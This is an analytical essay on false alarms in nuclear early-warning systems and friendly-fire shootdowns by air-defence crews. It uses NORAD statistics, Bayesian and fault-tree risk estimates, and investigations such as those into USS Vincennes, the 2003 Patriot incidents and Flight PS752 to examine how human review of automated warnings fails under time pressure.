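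Boris Yeltsin's part in this is the weakest evidence. The Russian president announced the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects the president to his military advisers and lets him follow the situation, so using it shows that the warning had reached him, but not that he was considering a launch. Russia has never released the official details. Forden writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack, but writes a few paragraphs later that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack on the way. The second claim is better supported because it follows from where the satellites were. Yeltsin seems to have held an emergency consultation with reasonably good information, and no public evidence shows that he came close to ordering a launch.

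### What gave the false alarms away

Independent sensor data showed that the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were false, and was probably the main reason the 1995 alarm ended. Each time, people could check data that had not passed through the part of the system causing the trouble. The Mount Hebo officers had a weaker check because their second radar was of the same general kind as the first and might have produced the same error. Petrov had no second source until enough time had passed for ground radars to detect any missiles.

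An implausible attack pattern helped people recognize the false alarm in June 1980 and was Petrov's main argument for doubting the warning in 1983. Judging a warning by its pattern is less dependable, because it relies on knowing how an enemy would attack. Five missiles seemed too few to Petrov, but in 1995 a single missile was alarming because it could have been the start of a larger attack. The simulated attack of November 1979 looked entirely plausible, so this test would not have exposed it as false.

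The Soviet command's distrust of a new system may have played a part in 1983, but this is only Forden's suggestion. Political context is even harder to identify as a deciding factor in any of the six alarms. In September 1983 it made a real attack seem more likely, since NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and Soviet leaders feared that a coming exercise was cover for an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms could have gone much worse during a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment.

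### The precautions that came first

In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a routine exercise, and the early projection for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers resolved the warning within five minutes of convening a threat assessment conference. But *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and that the President's command aircraft was rolling as it started.

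SAC acted just as early on both days in June 1980, and on 3 June the Pacific command aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the attack false. In November 1979, fighters and the command aircraft took off during an alarm that lasted minutes. Hart and Goldwater called the bomber alert prudent, and bomber crews can shut their engines down again. But the Soviet Union might see these steps. Brezhnev complained in his November message that a false signal had put American forces on alert. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers who saw such an alert might start one of their own. An unnamed official would only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

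## How often does the system raise a false alarm, and what does one alarm prove?

The six famous alarms were a tiny fraction of the warnings that crews had to judge. According to Hart and Goldwater, the American command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They also held 78 calls in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, about detections that might have threatened North America. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference four times in those eighteen months and never called a missile attack conference.

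The routine calls came after a sensor had picked up a harmless physical event, after staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings, or after a missile test, so they were not really false alarms. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes the Pentagon opening a display conference whenever sensors detected a launch, while NORAD checked with the sensor sites. The 78 and the 69 are better measures of how often somebody had to ask whether an attack was coming. These counts mainly cover what the sensors picked up. NORAD spokesmen thought that faulty computers or communications equipment sent out false information another two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

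NORAD's own annual figures run from 1977 to 1983.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Calls about possible threats rose almost sixfold, while serious conferences stopped after 1980. A change of practice may partly explain why the conferences stopped. By 1984, if a sensor site could not confirm a detection, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault before bringing in senior officers.

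Even small counts of threat assessment conferences are uncertain. On 21 June 1978 a computer mistake at a radar set off one that lasted seven minutes. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski it was the third that year, but NORAD's table lists only two for all of 1978.

Later figures are scarce. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD had chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Its risk estimate therefore uses the figures above, which are now more than forty years old.

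### Why a sensitive detector gives false warnings

Some harmless events look more like a launch than some real launches do, so engineers have to trade missed launches against false reports. If they lower the threshold at which the computer reports a launch, it detects more missiles but also mistakes sunlight for a launch more often.

Turner (1969) illustrates the trade-off with a hypothetical system in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses. The system has to warn of 20 missiles launched within five minutes, and it has a 70% chance of detecting each launch. Natural events also cause false detections at random. The computer counts all detections in the past five minutes and issues a warning when the count reaches a threshold, N.

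chance of warning = probability that the system detects at least N of the 20 missiles

false warnings per hour = r × (rT)^(N−1) × e^(−rT) ÷ (N−1)!

Here r is the number of false detections per hour and T is the five-minute window, expressed in hours. The false-warning formula multiplies the rate of false detections by the chance that exactly N − 1 others have just arrived, so that one more brings the count up to the threshold. With 20 false detections an hour, Turner's formulas give these results:

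| Threshold (N) | Chance of warning of a real attack | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.9% | 235 a year |
| 11 | 95% | 1.5 a year |
| 14 | 61% | 1 in about 250 years |

Raising or lowering the threshold of 11 detections by three changes the false-warning rate by a factor of more than a hundred. At 8, the crew would get four or five false warnings a week, and at 14 the system would miss about four attacks in ten. The rate is almost as sensitive to conditions the designers don't control. At the original threshold, halving the false detections to 10 an hour would cut false warnings from three every two years to one in about 600 years.

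A better sensor eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Turner noted that if the system detected 99% of launches, engineers could raise the threshold to 19, but an enemy could then launch 18 missiles without triggering a warning.

Turner proposed using different thresholds for different responses. Two false warnings a year might be acceptable if they only alerted crews, but a warning that could lead to a launch would need a stricter test. The rule that sent bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980 worked like a very low threshold. Turner also pointed out that nobody can fully test such a system. Foreign missile launches provide a partial test, but engineers have to infer how the system would perform in a mass attack. They therefore know much more about how often it is wrong in peacetime than about how well it would work in a war.

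### From an alarm to a probability

If real attacks are rarer than false warnings, most warnings will be false, even when the system detects every attack and seldom gives a false warning. The frequency of real attacks is called the base rate, and Bayes' rule shows how to take it into account.

Let A stand for a real attack and E for the alarm. The probability that both occur can be written in two ways:

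P(A) × P(E given A) = P(E) × P(A given E)

The same equation holds with "no attack" in place of A. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(E given attack) ÷ P(E given no attack)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alarm is when there is an attack than when there isn't.

If a real attack came once in 1,000 years on average and the system always detected it, officers would deal with 78,000 false alarms about possible threats for every real one at the 1979 rate. Any single alarm would then have about a 1 in 78,000 chance of being real. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks, so this is only an illustration. Serious conferences are rarer than these alarms. At four in eighteen months, or about 2.7 a year, the chance that one is real would be about 1 in 2,700. At the longer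 series' rate of six in seven years, it would be about 1 in 860. Even if attacks were ten times as likely as assumed, any one of these alarms would almost certainly be false.

The answer is very different in a crisis. A rate of 2.7 serious false alarms a year averages about 0.05 a week, so the likelihood ratio for a serious alarm in a given week is about 19.5. The table applies that ratio to three estimates of the chance of an attack in the week ahead.

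| Situation | Chance of attack that week, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Calm (one attack in 1,000 years) | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Crisis | 1% | 16% |
| Severe crisis | 10% | 68% |

The sensor evidence is the same in every row. An adviser who thought an attack 1% likely and another who thought it 10% likely could look at the same screen, both reason correctly, and disagree about whether the country was probably under attack. Much of the decision therefore depends on the reviewer's prior belief, which comes from intelligence reports, the news and personal judgement. No one can check these in the minutes available.

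The crisis figures may well be too high, because they assume that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in peacetime. Serious false alarms might be ten times as frequent in a crisis, because forces are on the move and officers are quicker to escalate. The likelihood ratio would then fall to about 2, and the 16% to about 2%. Nobody has measured the crisis rate. Borning (1987) observed in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the American and Soviet systems had never, as far as was publicly known, operated with both sides on high alert.

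NORAD's procedures made the prior belief even more important. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to justify that assessment. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack, and in a nuclear crisis it would treat an unexplained sensor failure as evidence that an attack had begun.

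Under Bayes' rule, reviewers should take the political situation into account, but in proportion. A 1% chance of war should not count for as much as a radar track. Chambers and colleagues count attention to politics as a safeguard against false warnings. It is one in calm times, but in a crisis it makes a false alarm more convincing.

The machine's own confidence figure can't replace this calculation. Borning writes that when the Thule radar picked up the moon in 1960, the system reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Its designers had not considered that the radar might detect the moon. Such a figure can account only for the innocent explanations its designers included, and it leaves out how rare massive attacks are.

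### What a second sensor adds

The two-sensor check multiplies the sensors' likelihood ratios. Suppose the crisis-week alarm, which has a 16% chance of being real, came from a satellite. If radar would show a real attack 95% of the time, and would coincidentally show a matching attack in one of every 1,000 false alarms, then radar confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 950. It raises the probability of an attack from 16% to 99.5%. A clear radar screen lowers the probability to about 1%, roughly where it stood before the alarm.

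In calm times, even this confirmation would raise the probability that the alarm is real from 1 in 2,700 to about 26%, so it would still probably be false.

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. If a false alarm has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in the computer that processes their data, the radar display will always seem to confirm the satellite's warning.

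| Share of false alarms with a cause common to both sensors | Likelihood ratio of the radar's confirmation | Chance of a real attack in the crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 99.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 79% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 27% |

If only one false alarm in twenty has a cause that produces false readings from both kinds of sensor, most of the benefit of checking the second kind is lost. The officers would see the two kinds of sensor agree in all three cases, and couldn't tell from the screen which case they were in. The direct sensor feeds of November 1979 avoided this problem because they bypassed the computer with the test data.

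Turner found a similar effect within a single system. If one natural event triggers several detectors and the computer does not link them to the same event, false detections arrive in clusters. In his example, 20.6 separate false detections an hour produce two false warnings a year. The same number of detections produces 149 false warnings if they arrive in pairs, and more than 1,000 if they arrive in threes. The five missiles reported to Petrov probably had a common cause of this kind, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than five.

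People can connect unrelated reports when they interpret them. Borning retells a case from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack. The reports seemed connected because officers were interpreting all of them with the same war in mind.

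If the sensors really are independent, how often two false alarms would coincide by chance depends heavily on which alarms are counted. An ICBM takes 30 minutes to arrive and a launch takes about three, so the second alarm would have to come within 27 minutes of the first. With one serious false alarm a year, arriving at random, this would happen about once in 19,500 years. With 143 alarms a year, the average for possible threats from 1977 to 1983, it would happen about once a year. Most of those pairs would be harmless, because officers clear up most alarms within minutes and two unrelated errors would seldom show the same missiles.

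An alarm can also be dangerous without any second sensor, if nobody manages to explain it before the deadline. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated how likely this was during a crisis, though not how likely the crisis was. Barrett and colleagues adopted their approach and assumed that the chance of an alarm lasting beyond the deadline falls exponentially with time:

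chance that the alarm is still unresolved = e^(−w/y)

In this formula, w is the time available for the decision and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, about three and a half minutes. If leaders act on a single type of sensor, the United States has about 20 minutes to decide on an apparent ICBM attack and a little over three on an apparent submarine attack, by the model's central estimates. About 0.3% of ICBM alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline, compared with about 40% of submarine alarms. The model assumes an exponential curve, which nobody has tested against records, but the difference between the two percentages is so large that it would probably remain under a different curve.

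### How likely is a war started by a false alarm?

No such war has ever happened, so we can't calculate its frequency from past cases. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how engineers handle the same problem for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, by estimating how likely each step leading to a disaster is. Barrett and colleagues applied this method to the risk of such a war between the United States and Russia.

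Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. It multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen and adds the probabilities of alternative paths. In calm times, a war requires a serious false alarm, a failure to stop it before it reaches the leader, and a leader who decides to launch. For a crisis, they add a path through alarms that nobody resolves in time, because they assume that a single type of sensor is then enough. They also include a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this adds little.

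| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Possible-threat alarms | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Serious false alarms | None or two a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| A US-Russian crisis | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One case, Yeltsin in 1995 |
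| Leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

The computer ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. The average result was a 2% chance of war by false alarm each year, and the median was 0.9%. The 90% range was 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. In a second version, where no leader would ever launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with an even wider range.

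The one-in-three figure is doubtful because it mainly reflects how little evidence there is. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the single case in which a leader had considered a warning and had not launched. With no failures in n cases, this method gives an average failure rate of 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is one in three when n is 1. It is hard to believe that a president would start a nuclear war in response to one in three false alarms when tensions are low.

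The same method has an odd effect on the rest of the model, as a rough calculation for calm times shows. The two countries together would have about 1.7 serious false alarms a year, or 63 in the 37 years the model covers. If officers stopped all 63, their chance of failing to stop the next one would be 1 in 65 by this method.

1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 = about 0.9% a year

If there had been half as many alarms, the officers would have stopped only 32, so the chance of missing the next one would rise to about 1 in 34, and the yearly risk would hardly change. Barrett and colleagues report a milder form of this effect in the full model, where fewer false alarms reduce the risk by less than one would expect. Better sensors would surely help more than that. The model understates their benefit because its estimate of the officers' reliability depends only on how many false alarms they have stopped.

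The paper advises readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends. It says that some of its inputs are probably too high, but that the failures it leaves out would raise the total. It also assumes that Russia's system behaves like the American one.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because a doubtful input such as the one-in-three figure for the leader affects every option similarly. In the model, if one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% a year, or to 0.3% if both did. If both countries took their forces off alert half the time, without revealing when, it would fall to 0.5%. The result for part-time alert follows almost directly from the assumption that a force off alert cannot respond to a false alarm. The submarine result is more informative, because it comes from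 the extra minutes officers would have to resolve an alarm.

Other estimates are similar. Barrett and colleagues quote an earlier estimate by Hellman of about 1% a year for nuclear war between the two countries from all causes. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, calculated that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years was more than 50%, counting crises and conventional wars as well as false alarms. Spread evenly, that is also about 1% a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and all three estimates rely on the same short history.

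We can't settle the matter from history either. If the risk of war were 2% a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without one would be 47%. At 0.9% a year it would be 72%, so the peaceful outcome is unsurprising in both cases.

### What does a record of caught alarms prove?

Scott Sagan made the best-known case for pessimism in his 1993 book on nuclear accidents. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in organisations whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack between them. Extra safeguards make such a system more complicated and can themselves cause failures, and an organisation that wants to appear reliable has reasons to explain away its failures. The American alarms give him some support. The November 1979 alarm came from testing new warning software, and the alarm of 6 June 1980 came from NORAD's attempt to reproduce an earlier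 fault.

In a 2017 article, Bruno Tertrais reviewed the close calls since 1945 and doubted that they had come as near to war as people say. Chambers and colleagues cite him for their claim that officers caught every false warning in time. Defense Secretary Brown had expressed the same confidence in a 1980 memo quoted by Time. He admitted that automated warnings would sometimes mislead, but told Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

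A perfect record can't show that there is no chance, although it can set a limit. If each alarm has a probability p of getting past the reviewers, the chance of n alarms without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Record without a failure | Number of cases | Highest failure rate per case |
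|---|---|---|
| Possible-threat alarms, 1977–83 | 999 | 0.3% |
| Possible-threat alarms, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
| False alarm that reached a national leader, 1995 | 1 | 95% |

Even the longest record of dismissed alarms puts only a loose limit on the yearly risk. A failure rate of 0.3% with 143 alarms a year would still allow a failure every two or three years. After a large number of alarms, n, without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate per alarm is close to 3 ÷ n. Multiplying that by the number of alarms per year gives a yearly limit of about 3 divided by the number of years, however many alarms the officers dismissed in that time. The 37 years without a war that Barrett and colleagues consider give a tighter limit, about 8% a year, because they cover a longer period.

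Tertrais and the IDA team could fairly object that this arithmetic treats each alarm as a random trial and ignores how the officers recognized it as false. In June 1980 they had three separate reasons for disbelief within minutes, and nobody who has read the documents would put the chance of failure that morning at 53%. The reason a safeguard worked is better evidence than the number of times it worked, and it also shows what the safeguard depends on. In June 1980, it depended on a direct view of working sensors and a calm political situation.

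The record has another weakness, which more false alarms would not fix. Every alarm so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking at the screen would have the same perfect score. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer would respond differently to a real attack, and no reviewer has ever faced one. The closest thing to a test was in March 1980, when officers correctly worked out within minutes that real missiles over the Pacific were not an attack.

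The optimists seem to be mostly right about the alarms that have occurred. American officers caught them with several checks still remaining, and "minutes from nuclear war" is a poor description of most of them. Sagan is concerned with conditions that NORAD's published counts don't cover. The counts include no crisis comparable to Cuba in 1962, when officers would have had reason to expect an attack and a single type of sensor might have been enough to convince them. Because there are no recorded cases of a serious false alarm in such a week, the record can't rule out a failure rate as high as 100%.

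## When has human review failed under the same time pressure?

No false warning of nuclear attack has led to a launch, so the nuclear record has no example of human review failing completely, but air defence has several. Air defence crews also have minutes or seconds to judge a track (the computer's running record of an object on radar), and some have fired on aircraft that were no threat. Investigators then worked out what the equipment had shown and what the people involved had believed.

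### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and records what they do. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used its recordings in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attached their own opinions to the report.

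Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Iran had moved F-14 fighters there the week before, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
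| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain says he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; warnings by radio go unanswered |
| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin; the captain decides to fire |
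| 9:54:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 9:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The "assumed enemy" label came from a standing instruction that applied to every track originating in Iran. Crist later ordered that instruction corrected. The F-14 label came from a mistake with the equipment that reads aircraft identification codes. The supervisor selected the airliner on the screen as it took off, but the code reader stayed set to the range of the airfield for almost 90 seconds, until someone moved it by hand. During that time it probably picked up a military aircraft parked on the ground.

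The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain, because the airliner climbed all the way. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who had become certain that the aircraft was an F-14. The coordinator reported a descent at every gap in the conversation and was shouting by the end, although the coordinator's own console must have shown a climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit a story they already believe. Three others in the room also thought the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have concluded this independently.

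The correct altitude was available throughout. Seconds after the captain turned the key, the ship's data link was sending other ships an altitude of 12,500 feet. But the four large screens in front of the commanders could not display altitude in real time. It appeared as one number among about a dozen items on each console's small read-out, and an operator had to compare successive numbers to tell that the aircraft was climbing. Captain William Rogers normally left the read-out to his operators and was busy with the speedboats and a jammed gun. His air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

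The large screen showed the label "F-14" because an operator had typed it in. Anyone who checked the identification there would have seen a colleague's mistake displayed as if it came from the computer.

A confusing track number may have added to the error. Aegis first called the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it. Cox, the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the computer then gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier, and that when Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate answer about the jet. Fogarty found no mix-up of tracks, but his finding covers only duplicate uses of 4131. His timeline shows an operator on Vincennes briefly selecting a distant aircraft numbered 4474, which was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, but its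 speed was about 380. Cox's explanation fits those speeds well, though the timeline doesn't show anyone reading them to Rogers.

If he is right, the people were not solely at fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), in the Texas National Security Review, traces the shootdown to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. Crowe thought Aegis had performed as designed, but he wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

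### Two more reviewers, and no correction

Rogers asked the admiral commanding the task force, who agreed that he could fire if he warned the aircraft first. The admiral knew only what Vincennes had told him by radio, and the investigators found that he had no time to verify it. His approval was therefore not an independent check on the crew's judgement.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had a better chance of catching the error. Its captain, David Carlson, saw a steady climb and no fighter radar, and concluded that the aircraft was no threat. According to Cox, he said nothing because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more powerful radar, had a better picture. Carlson's conclusion shows that the evidence was good enough for a correct answer in the time available. It doesn't prove that Rogers should have judged as calmly, because Carlson was not in a gunfight and the airliner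 was not heading for his ship.

The mistake spread up the chain of command after the shootdown. Crowe told reporters that the plane had been diving and was outside its air corridor, but Fogarty's report contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The three senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the errors probably made no difference, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship in battle and Rogers could treat it as hostile until someone proved otherwise, which no one did.

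Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but if a correct altitude and a correct code would not have changed the decision, the crew had no realistic way to save an airliner that didn't answer its radio. Crist's reading seems more likely, because Rogers had responded to evidence earlier. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

According to the investigators, about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between Rogers first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Some of that pressure was avoidable. Cox writes that Rogers had violated standing orders by taking his ship into Iranian waters to pursue the speedboats, and that other Navy officers thought he had created his own predicament.

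### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when few friendly aircraft would be in the way. Patriot had to work in crowded airspace, where its rules for classifying what it tracked were much more likely to be wrong.

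On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and on the crew's display it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent a signal requesting an identification code, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

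The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq had, and that the descending Tornado met them. The jet's identification equipment had failed, probably without warning the aircrew. The battery should also have been able to check a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the settings. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery.

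If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile as it continued its approach. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, radio interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

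An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight. The standby setting had seemed to give humans a veto, but it worked only if everyone remembered which mode the system was in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance in the war and found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that Patriot batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights.

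These numbers illustrate the base-rate problem. Patriot fired on only 11 targets, and two were aircraft from its own side, so about 18% of its engagements were mistaken. The error rate looks far lower, about one in 20,000, when measured against all 41,000 flights. An operator deciding whether to trust a particular "missile" on the screen needed to know the 18% figure.

### Why is a mostly reliable machine hard to supervise?

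After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks such vigilance is too much to ask of people. Each day without an error makes checking seem less necessary. Operators who rarely control the system by hand also lose the skill and awareness of the situation they would need to take over. When something goes wrong, they spend part of that minute working out what is happening.

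He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the console. He is no longer sure that any amount of training would be enough. American law and policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. In his experience, developers and commanders felt they had met the requirement if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

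Hawley is defending a position he has held for a long time, but he described these dangers in a 1992 paper, before the events, which is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Over-trust was only part of the cause. A working identification code would have saved the Tornado however much the Patriot crew trusted the system, and the British inquiry listed several other contributing factors. Laboratory research on automation bias can better separate the effect of trust from other causes.

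The Air Force responded by requiring one of its controllers to approve each Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to get that approval. There were no more Patriot shootdowns in the war, but luckily there were also no more Iraqi missiles to stop.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

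The crew had moved their Tor-M1 launcher, a vehicle with its own radar and missiles, without realigning it with north. According to the *Factual Report* from Iran's civil aviation authority, this added 107 degrees to the direction of everything the operator saw. The airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from the southwest rather than the airport.

Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the crew tried to notify a coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the message didn't get through. The centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have spotted the mistake at once. The operator fired without receiving an answer, though Iran's rules gave an operator who lost contact with the centre no authority to fire, according to the passages quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*.

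The operator fired again 30 seconds later. Canada's Forensic Team, which the government set up to examine the shootdown, concluded that the operator had watched the first missile fail to destroy the target before firing the second. The extra half-minute of observation didn't help, because it came from the same misaligned radar and showed only that the target was still flying.

Iran blamed the operator, but Canada's Forensic Team thought that let the commanders off too easily. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team argued that the command post directly above the crew should have noticed an error of more than 100 degrees, because it would have shown every aircraft in the wrong place. The team found no evidence of jamming and suggested that the command network may have been overloaded. Its criticism is persuasive, but Iran has released too little information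 to establish what the command post knew.

### USS Gettysburg and the war with Iran

On 22 December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking shipping. They shot down one and narrowly missed the other. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to Business Insider.

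The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly than it had judged Rogers. Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent given what his crew told him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the Gettysburg captain's decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation described a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Commanders recognised the danger to their own jets only when it was too late to stop the shot.

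More such errors have occurred in the 2026 war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, after Iran had launched drones and missiles in the area. The pilot survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes the military's explanation as a preliminary assessment. Neither case yet has a public account of what the screens showed or how long anyone had to decide, so they show that such mistakes still happen but not why.

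### How the failures differ

| Shootdown | What the equipment indicated | What people did | The check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Reported a descending F-14 | USS Sides had the right answer and kept quiet |
| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile (wrong) | Agreed and fired | The battery had no direct link to headquarters |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile (wrong) | Readied launchers that then fired automatically | The standby setting |
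| Flight 752 | An aircraft approaching from the wrong direction | Judged it a threat and fired | The coordination centre never got the message |

Gettysburg doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the published findings blame both the equipment and the crew.

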